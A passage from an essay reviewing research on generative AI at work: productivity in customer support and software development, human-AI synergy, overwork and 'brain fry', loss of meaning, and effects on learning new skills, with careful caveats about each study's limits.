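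Many people who had the assistant rarely used it. On an average day they used its suggestions in about 29% of their chats, and 18% never used it. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of access and the effect of use separately. They essentially calculated the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the amount of use that access caused. For example, access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points and the share of chats with AI by 22.8 percentage points, so the estimated effect of going from no AI to AI in every chat is 0.042/0.228, or about 0.18 points.

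| | Effect of access | Estimated effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers who return with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column is calculated as if each additional chat with AI helps as much as the one before. It therefore can't show whether a worker who uses AI in 30% of chats should use it in 60%, and Ni and colleagues say their study can't identify the best level of use.

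With the AI assistant, customers got faster service and rated it higher, but they came back with the same problem just as often. This may be because the assistant did not change Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer. A company that looked only at ratings would overestimate how much the assistant helped.

The effects again depended on skill, which Ni and colleagues measured by each worker's ratings in the previous four weeks. Access to the AI raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and 0.08 in the middle fifth, but lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. The top fifth still had higher ratings than the lowest fifth.

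Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI disrupted how Alibaba's best support workers divided their attention between the two or three chats they handle at once. When these workers used the AI, they spent about 27% more time away from each chat, although this result is only marginally significant. They also replied 9% more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. There was little sign that the AI gave them worse suggestions, and they used fewer suggestions than the weakest workers did. So AI that speeds up one step can still harm the whole job. Ruth, for instance, might start a second report while the first still needs her attention.

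The size of the gains and losses is less certain. Some workers in the lowest fifth had probably had an unlucky month and would have scored better in the next one anyway. Comparing them with workers from the same fifth who did not have the assistant should correct for this. But ratings in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 points with the assistant, and the estimated effect was 0.81, which would mean that the comparison workers did not improve at all. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.16 with the assistant, and the estimated effect was −0.28, which would mean that the comparison workers improved, although they would be expected to slip back a little. The estimates may therefore include some ordinary movement towards the average. The rise in returning customers is harder to explain this way, because Ni and colleagues did not sort workers by it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data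 for the same problem and found no strong sign of it.

### Tasks the AI can and cannot do

The assistant mostly helped support workers with things it did well. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave management consultants access to GPT-4 for tasks it could do and for one just beyond its abilities. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks it could do, and worked 25.1% faster on them, than consultants without it. On the task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

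Dell'Acqua and co-authors called the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier, because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it. Their results come from an old model, and current models can do far more. Mollick (2026), one of the co-authors, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the frontier is still jagged, but the gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, so they are harder to describe. Workers may also find them harder to notice.

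A worker's existing knowledge can matter more for some parts of a task than for others. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when participants had to carry out the work, those whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than experts in it. This is a problem for Autor's hope that AI will let more people do expert work, at least when they have to carry out the work as well as plan it.

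### Help with one step or with the whole task

Unlike these experiments, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) compared people who work like Ruth with people who work like Owen. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and recorded their screens and keystrokes. The tasks included analysing stock data, checking attendance records and designing a company's website. The freelancers could use any tools they liked.

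People who used AI for augmentation, for example by asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people who did not use AI, while those who had AI do the entire task worked 17.7% slower. The slower group spent their time reading, correcting and debugging what the AI had made, and their sequence of steps matched that of people without AI only 40% of the time. For people who used AI for augmentation, the match was 77%, close to the 84% match among people who worked without AI.

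The contrast is striking, but the groups were very small. About a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for augmentation, which comes to roughly nine people against three. These freelancers also chose how to use it. Wang and colleagues note that people with less expertise in a task were more likely to have AI do all of it, and they might have been slow anyway. With three people per task, one slow freelancer or one difficult task could also have produced much of the difference. The study plausibly explains that delegation can waste time because checking and repairing a result can take longer than producing it, but it can't show how often this happens. A better AI would also leave less to repair.

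### Experienced developers

People who know their work very well may also gain little from AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial with software developers, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

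METR's second experiment included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the original developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size. Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. But the estimates probably understate the speed-up, since the second experiment missed many of the people and tasks that would have benefited most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

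Early-2025 tools probably slowed these developers down, and later ones probably speed them up by an unknown amount. Both experiments measured only time, but some developers in the second said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed when they had AI. As in the Alibaba experiment, the estimates measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, not the gain from using it more deeply.

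### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

An AI can improve a person's work even when the AI would have done better alone. Suppose Ruth finds the right cause of 700 out of 1,000 overruns by herself, and an AI alone finds 800. If she finds 750 with the AI's help, her work has improved, but the company would have had more correct answers using only the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), use the word "synergy" only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

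They pooled 106 experiments and found no synergy on average. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, as Margondai and colleagues report them.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

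On average, people did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, they tended to make its results worse. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate modern language models, and results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

The pattern has a simple explanation, though. Suppose the AI answers first and Ruth decides whether to change its answer. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that she corrects and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Together they get this share of cases right:

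a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)c > as, which means Ruth has to correct more answers than she spoils. The better the AI is, the fewer wrong answers there are to correct. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 4% of the right ones.

| AI alone, correct out of 1,000 | Ruth corrects | Ruth spoils | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 32 | 868 |
| 950 | 25 | 38 | 937 |

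Ruth checks equally well in both rows, but she improves the weaker AI's results and worsens the stronger one's. To improve the stronger AI's results, she would have to overrule it less often or get better at choosing when to overrule it.

People seem to find it difficult to judge when to follow an AI's advice. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently did not take much of its good advice. In another experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%.

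A person and an AI may do better if they divide the steps of a task than if both judge the same answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an AI agent failed at a data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. This was a single demonstration, but the method is easy to copy when people can readily identify the AI's weak step.

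### More output and more value

Owen could use AI to write three reports in the time he used to spend on one. If management needs only one, writing all three would triple his output but barely change the value of his work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

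One likely reason for the gap is that people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but isn't very important to the project. Using AI doesn't give the researcher days to spare, because they wouldn't have spent those days on the dashboard anyway.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial in which developers misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

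Individual gains can also create work for other people. CircleCI makes software that automatically builds and tests new code, and O'Reilly cites the company's analysis of 28 million runs across thousands of teams. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its product fell by 7%. More than a quarter of builds failed, the highest failure rate in five years.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports a similar pattern. It cites data from Faros AI, another software company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains lasted, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These figures come from companies' data on their customers rather than from experiments, and other changes in the industry may have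 contributed. But they fit the idea that when AI makes code quicker to write, a team's progress depends more on how fast people can check it. A study that measured only the developers who wrote the code would find a benefit from deeper use that might not hold for the team.

### Stronger agents

Most of these results come from tools far weaker than those of late 2026. To find out how close current AI is to doing real jobs, the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

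In November, Hong (2026) published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

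These tests show how good the results would be if a worker delegated a whole task and changed nothing. They come from one organisation with demanding work, and they don't measure how well its staff would do with the same models. They suggest that checking by the worker still adds value. A check by a second AI might not bring the same benefit, if AI can't reliably recognise better work.

Stronger agents could also change which workers gain from AI. At both companies in the customer-support studies, the assistant suggested messages and the worker ran the conversation. If an agent ran the whole conversation, strong and weak workers would deliver the same work unless they changed the agent's output. Weak workers would gain more than they did from suggestions. Strong workers would gain only if the agent was better than they were or if they could correct its mistakes without spoiling what it got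 right.

An agent that scores 82% could be more awkward for Owen than one that scores 40%, because he would have to read a mostly good report closely to find what was wrong with it. If the models' weaknesses at Epoch carry over to his work, he should first check whether the agent has picked out the overrun that matters most.

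## Workload, fatigue and the meaning of work

An agent that writes most of a report well can save Owen hours of drafting, but he may end the day more tired if he spends it looking for one wrong explanation. AI can change how much work people have, how hard they must concentrate and how they feel about the result. In terms of job demands–resources theory, it can remove one demand and add another. Many studies of these effects compare people who use more AI with people who use less, so they can't show whether working like Ruth is easier than working like Owen.

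### From saved time to higher expectations

Roughly one in three workers who use AI in their jobs say it saves them one to two hours, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Whether this makes them less tired depends on what they do with the time.

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a US technology company whose 200 employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye and co-author Aruna Ranganathan concluded that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, often without being asked.

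In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described how this happened. People began doing work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent the AI prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their days had fewer natural breaks. They also did several tasks at once, for example by reviewing code while agents ran in the background.

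Ye thinks these habits can turn into a vicious cycle. People use AI to do more, managers come to expect the higher output, and people then have to do even more. Suppose Owen writes four reports a month at 10 hours each. AI cuts this to 6 hours each, so he could finish in 24 hours. But he is curious about parts of the business that nobody has examined, so he writes two extra reports, which brings his total to 36 hours. His manager likes them and starts asking every analyst for seven reports a month. Owen now spends 42 hours on reports, compared with 40 before he had AI, and an analyst without AI would need 70.

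Total hours rise when the number of reports grows by a larger factor than the time per report shrinks. The number of Owen's reports grew by a factor of 1.75 (from 4 to 7), while the time per report shrank by a factor of 1.67 (from 10 hours to 6), so his total rose from 40 hours to 42. At six reports, his total was still 36 hours.

Ye was most surprised by the contrast between how people felt while using AI and how they felt about their work overall. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. Looking back, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A survey about a single session with AI could therefore produce more positive results than one about the past month.

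The study describes in detail how the cycle might work, but it covers only one company, so it can't show how common the cycle is. It also has no comparison group, and a technology company might have become busier without AI. Ye and Ranganathan describe the research as still in progress.

### Testing the cycle with logs and diaries

The best test of whether individuals fill the time they save is a randomised experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). It covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom got Microsoft's Copilot, an AI tool built into their software for email, meetings and writing. The researchers used the software's logs to measure how people spent their time over six months. They counted anyone who used Copilot in at least half the weeks after the experiment started as a regular user.

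| Hours per week | Before | Effect of access | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside regular working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Online meetings | 5.22 | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular AI use cut email outside working hours by about 38%, whereas the employees in Ye's study let work spread into their evenings. Regular users replied to about as many email conversations and completed about as many documents as before, so they seem to have done the same work in less time.

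This is good evidence that AI can reduce at least one kind of overwork, but it doesn't rule out the cycle Ye described. Email is only part of the working day, and workers may have spent the saved hours on tasks the logs didn't cover. More importantly, few of these workers' colleagues had Copilot, whereas everybody in Ye's company had AI. Even among the half of workers whose close colleagues were most likely to have Copilot, an average of only 37% of those colleagues had it. A manager has little reason to raise a whole team's targets because one member has a new tool.

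Time diaries suggest that AI makes people work longer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used one-day diaries of everything people did, collected by a US government survey between 2004 and 2023 from 124,385 people outside the technology sector. It measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its task descriptions matched the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, working in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rather than the 25th was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. Over the whole period, the difference was 2.25 hours. People in more exposed occupations spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

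An increase of 3.75 hours a week seems too large for AI use alone to explain. If a quarter of workers in the more exposed occupations used generative AI in 2023, and only their hours changed, each would have had to work 15 more hours a week to raise the average that much. Something else probably contributed, such as other changes in office work after the pandemic. But the increase was larger in places where people searched Google more for AI, as we would expect if AI were at least part of the cause.

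AI could also lengthen the working day of people who never use it. Jiang and colleagues found that when the pandemic moved work into people's homes, hours rose more in occupations that were more exposed to AI for monitoring workers. They also found that after ChatGPT's release, hours rose more in occupations that AI complements. If AI makes an extra hour of a worker's effort more productive, the employer gains more from that hour and the worker may too, so both have a reason to extend the day. The ChatGPT finding is relevant to augmentation and substitution, but it compares types of occupation rather than how individuals used AI.

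ActivTrak, a company that tracks employees' computer activity, has published data that appear to support both sides. It compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI (ActivTrak, 2026). Their time on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. No category rose by less than 27% (Fortune, 2026). If those categories covered all of a seven-hour day, the day would have grown to at least 8.9 hours. A more likely explanation is that many people started using AI when they were moving to a busier job or doing more of their work on a computer. ActivTrak had no comparison group to detect this.

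In another report, ActivTrak found that people who had built AI into their whole way of working averaged workdays of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for people who used it for individual tasks. The company interprets this as a sign of efficiency. But the two groups may have had different jobs, and people with more control over their day may find it easier to reorganise their work around AI and go home early.

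I trust the randomised experiment over the other data on hours, but only for what happens when a few people in a company get AI. To test the cycle, companies could give AI to whole teams chosen at random, including their managers, and record the teams' targets as well as their hours.

### The effort of overseeing AI

In March 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

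The 14% figure is hard to interpret. The question was about fatigue from "excessive" AI use, so respondents had to decide both that they were exhausted and that too much AI was the reason. They were also asked whether this had ever happened, so a single afternoon of fatigue counted the same as a year of it. The figure ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

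The survey is more informative about which uses of AI are associated with fatigue. People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work involved little. If people with little oversight rated their fatigue at 3.0 out of 5 on average, those with a lot would have rated theirs at about 3.4. The difference is noticeable, but whether it is large depends on how much people's ratings vary.

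People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks, however, had 15% lower burnout scores. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, the researchers explain that burnout measures mostly concern physical and emotional distress, whereas mental fatigue comes from overloading attention and working memory. Handing over a boring task can make a job less draining without making it less mentally demanding.

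Both of these uses involve substitution. If AI matches Owen's invoices reliably, he loses a dull task and has almost nothing new to worry about. If two agents each send him a draft to check, he has also handed over work, but now has to follow two lines of reasoning that aren't his own. So the strain of substitution may depend mostly on how much checking it leaves. Ruth's use could be tiring for a similar reason if the AI raises twenty objections to each draft and only three matter.

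BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* concludes that how people use AI matters, not how much they use. That seems too strong, because people in the survey also reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more. Someone with four tools may have a more chaotic job, though, which could lower their productivity however many tools they used.

*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that 34% of survey respondents with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. Those with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors. These are self-reports from a single survey, so both differences could partly reflect people having a bad month. BCG also sells advice on introducing AI, which could give it a reason either to publicise a problem it can help solve or to play down the harm.

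According to the researchers' article, quoted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), some earlier studies found that AI relieved exhaustion by taking over tiring tasks, while others found that it made burnout worse, sometimes in the same populations.

### Good days and bad days

Diary studies can help because they compare the same person's days of heavier and lighter AI use. Stable differences between people, such as an anxious temperament, can't explain why someone is more tired on one day than on another. In *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), employees reported daily on their use of AI that worked alongside them. More frequent use during the day was associated with both greater knowledge gain and information overload. Knowledge gain was associated with better performance by the end of the day, while overload was associated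 with worse performance and poorer recovery from work.

The two effects on performance partly cancel out. Suppose an extra hour with AI raises Ruth's performance by 5 points out of 100 through learning and lowers it by 3 through overload, for a net gain of 2. In the model that Shao and colleagues tested, only overload affects recovery, so she recovers less well in the evening even though her performance improves. The study compares amounts of augmentation, and it suggests that Ruth's way of using AI has a drawback too.

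Even when researchers compare the same person across days, they can mistake the strain of a busy day for an effect of AI. If three department heads send Ruth conflicting figures on Tuesday, the conflict may lead her both to consult the AI more and to feel overloaded. Researchers could separate the effects of workload and AI by asking people to use AI on some randomly chosen days and not on others.

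People also differ in how they see the same amount of AI-supported work. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* followed 173 people in the US for ten days. It distinguishes between challenges, which people feel they can grow from, and hindrances, which get in the way. On days with more AI-supported work, people were more likely to see that work as a challenge. Whether they became more or less engaged depended partly on how they saw it. Shao and colleagues likewise found that a person's openness to experience and current mood influenced the effects of AI use.

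### Software professionals' accounts of stress

Software developers have probably had to adapt to AI more than most workers. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study published in September, 121 software professionals in 26 countries described their experiences. Technostress is strain from using technology or adapting to it. More than three-quarters of the participants used AI at work every day.

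The researchers asked participants about times when AI had made their job harder or more stressful. The answers fell into these groups, and one answer could belong to several.

| Theme | Participants out of 121 |
|---|---|
| Software became harder to understand, control or maintain | 63 |
| AI created extra work or made demands more intense | 59 |
| Adapting to AI and its limits was itself a strain | 29 |
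| Expectations, responsibilities or relations with colleagues changed | 10 |
| No difficult experience | 13 |

Much of the extra work was checking and repairing the AI's output. One participant said reviewing AI-generated code with subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch, and another found such reviewing more mentally exhausting than writing. In answer to a separate question, 22 participants described having less ownership of or control over code they were still responsible for.

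Some accounts fit the cycle that Ye described. One participant wrote, "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster", and had received more work as a result. But de Souza Santos and colleagues did not find a theme of technology intruding on people's private lives, although this intrusion is one of the standard forms of technostress and resembles what Ye saw. Participants may have experienced it but not mentioned it, since the question was about software work.

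We can't use these counts to estimate how many developers find AI stressful, because the question asked for difficult experiences, and some people who described them may like AI on the whole. The study also doesn't compare people who use AI in different ways or amounts. It does show what people find stressful, and checking work they don't fully understand comes up repeatedly. When asked about their careers, 55 participants worried that software jobs might not last, while 29 saw AI as an opportunity or no threat.

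### Ownership, confidence and the return to manual work

Even if AI makes work easier, people may feel that the result has little to do with them. Yidan Yin and co-authors tested this in one of the few experiments that directly compare ways of using AI. They gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some wrote without AI, some worked with AI on their own ideas, and some copied and pasted the AI's answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes.

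Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* compares people who copied with those who wrote both texts themselves.

| Outcome | After the first task | After the second task, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the text is their own | Nearly 20% lower | Not reported |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
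| Meaningfulness of the work | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment and satisfaction with the result | Up to 29% higher | Satisfaction 21% lower |

People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas gave ratings similar to those of people who had worked alone. They also avoided much of the drop in satisfaction on the second task. Copying was more pleasant at first, but people who copied then found writing without AI less satisfying. A company that surveyed its staff only while they had AI would miss this later drop.

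Satisfaction may have dropped because people who had just handed in a polished AI text judged their own writing by a higher standard. They may also have put in less effort the second time and written worse texts as a result. Independent graders could distinguish these explanations by scoring the second texts without knowing who had copied the first.

In the Penn State experiment, the loss of confidence and meaning persisted when people went back to writing, which suggests that it is hard to undo. But the second task came only minutes after the first, so the feeling may have faded by the next morning. The researchers also told people to copy, whereas Owen chooses to hand over his reports and checks some of the numbers, so he may feel more strongly that the reports are his. The experiment is strong evidence that how people use AI can change how they feel about a task, but weak evidence about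 how they will feel about their job after a year.

Larger experiments have found a similar problem when people stop using AI. Researchers at Zhejiang University ran four studies in which more than 3,500 participants wrote social media posts, drafted emails and brainstormed with and without generative AI. They measured participants' performance, motivation and sense of control (Advisory Board, *The pros and cons of using generative AI at work*, 2025). People's desire to do a task without AI fell once they had used it (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025). These studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't show whether Ruth would be less reluctant than Owen to work without AI.

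People may care who did the work even if the result is the same. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people in the Netherlands and the US learned that either an AI or a human had done a piece of creative work. People found the task less meaningful when they thought AI had done the work, and were less willing to put effort into it. The work was identical in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference. In an article on the experiment, Brookings suggests that lower motivation might help explain why large productivity gains in experiments haven't yet appeared in the wider economy, but this experiment did not test that.

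People who already like their jobs may lose less meaning when they use AI for a task. In *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), 408 people did a task either with AI or by hand. Those who used AI found the task less meaningful and felt less ownership, but the effects were weaker among people with high job satisfaction. They may get enough meaning from the rest of their work that one task matters less. In that case, Owen could let AI write his reports with little harm to his well-being if he enjoys questioning department heads, but not if writing was the part he liked.

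### Job satisfaction and the inverted U

Journal of Management Studies' *Curse or Blessing?* summarises Colin Schulz and co-authors' study of 509 large US companies between 2009 and 2020. They measured AI adoption by how much managers discussed it with analysts in earnings calls, and job satisfaction using more than 2.4 million employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. Satisfaction was highest at moderate levels of adoption and lower when adoption was below or above that.

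A common way to test for such a curve is to fit an equation like

S = a + bA − cA²

where S is satisfaction, A is AI adoption, and b and c are positive. Satisfaction peaks at A = b/(2c). For example, if b = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the peak is at A = 4. Companies at 2 and 6 would have equally satisfied staff, but more AI would make staff happier at the first company and less happy at the second.

Schulz and co-authors think that AI first takes over repetitive work and later starts on tasks that give people autonomy and status. In follow-up interviews, employees welcomed AI that filtered information or suggested options, but were wary of AI that dictated how they worked or overruled them. Satisfaction began to fall at a higher level of adoption in companies that were used to experimenting. In companies with strict rules for managing data, satisfaction rose less at first and fell less later.

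This curve compares companies by how much their managers talk about AI, so it is not a guide to how many hours a day Ruth should use it. Companies whose managers talk about AI constantly may also be reorganising or planning job cuts. The explanation based on repetitive and central tasks is about how companies use AI, but the main measure only captures how much. The data also end before chat assistants became common.

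More recent reviews suggest that managers matter as much as the technology. HR Dive reports an analysis of more than 500,000 Glassdoor reviews, in which employees who mentioned AI rated their company lower than colleagues who did not mention it. Employees who wrote negatively about AI gave senior leaders 2.04 out of 5, while those who wrote positively gave them 3.34. This gap was larger than the gaps for pay or work-life balance. Employees who distrust their managers may be more suspicious of AI, or managers may have lost employees' trust by introducing AI badly. People who like AI may also see no reason to mention it in a review.

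Workers give a more favourable picture when asked directly. In a 2026 survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, nearly 40% of US workers said that advanced AI tools had improved their job satisfaction, and about 6.7% said AI had harmed it, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Job Satisfaction Soars to Record High, Powered by Early AI Adopters*. Fortune (2026) reports that overall job satisfaction in the same survey was at a 39-year high. AI may have had little to do with that record, but it would be surprising if AI had already made most people's jobs much worse.

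These results don't contradict the evidence on fatigue. Someone can like their job more because AI has removed its dullest tasks, and still go home more tired because the tasks that remain all need close attention. The averages can also hide people who are doing badly. In the Conference Board's survey, nearly 40% of workers said AI had improved their job satisfaction, but 6.7% said it had made it worse. To help these workers, a company would need to know what they use AI for and how much of its work they have to check, as well as how often they use it.

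## Learning a new skill with AI

People can be productive with AI and satisfied with their jobs without getting any better at the work. This matters most when a task is new to them, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Suppose Ruth and Owen's company asks them to forecast next year's costs, which neither has done before. With AI, both could hand in an acceptable forecast. Whether they could make one without AI six months later depends on how they produced the first one.

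### Cognitive offloading

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive offloading as the use of external tools to reduce mental effort. People did this with notes and calculators long before AI. Offloading interferes with learning when someone finishes a task without the effort that would have taught them how to do it. For example, if Owen has AI write his forecast, he never makes the mistakes he would have learned from.

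Not all effort teaches people what they want to learn, though. If Ruth spends an hour finding out why her spreadsheet reads dates as text, she learns little about forecasting, so she could let AI fix the dates without losing much. AI can therefore speed up or prevent learning, depending on which effort it removes.

### Learning a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. All the developers then took a quiz on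 Trio without AI.

Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people need when AI writes the code. Developers without AI had more practice at this, since the median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

The developers with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant and waiting for answers. But this result depends on the task setup. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin therefore added syntax hints for the main experiment. Few workers get such hints, so AI may save learners more time at work than it did here.

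Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the developers and identified six patterns of AI use.

| Pattern | What the developers did | Developers | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Asked AI again and again to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| AI delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
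| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 developers who asked for concepts or explanations scored about 69% on average, roughly the same as developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The people with the lowest scores kept having AI fix their code without finding out why it had failed. They also took the longest, so saving time was not what stopped them from learning.

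The two developers with the highest average had AI write their code, as the delegators did, so both patterns are substitution. Unlike the delegators, these two then questioned the AI about what it had written. Owen might likewise learn something from a forecast he did not make if he spent half an hour asking why each figure was there.

However, the developers chose how to use the AI, and the groups are tiny. A developer who was struggling with Trio would have asked for more fixes and might have scored badly anyway, while one curious enough to question finished code might have scored 86% without AI. The experiment is good evidence that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but it can't show that developers who delegated to the AI would have scored higher by asking more questions.

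The recordings also suggest that extra work alone is not enough to improve learning. Developers who retyped the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz.

### Learning in a fixed amount of time

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI access improved learning. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the US, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it. Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. On a test a week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 50.0%.

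Both results have weaknesses. On the first test, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules by using outside help. The gain falls from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15 if everyone who later admitted this is left out, and to 0.24 if only those caught by a proctor are. On the second test, nobody admitted to breaking the rules and proctors saw no one do so. But if AI access had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on that test about 7% of the time.

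About 70% of the students with access used the AI. Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the students' chat logs and classify how they used it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group did compared with students who had no AI.

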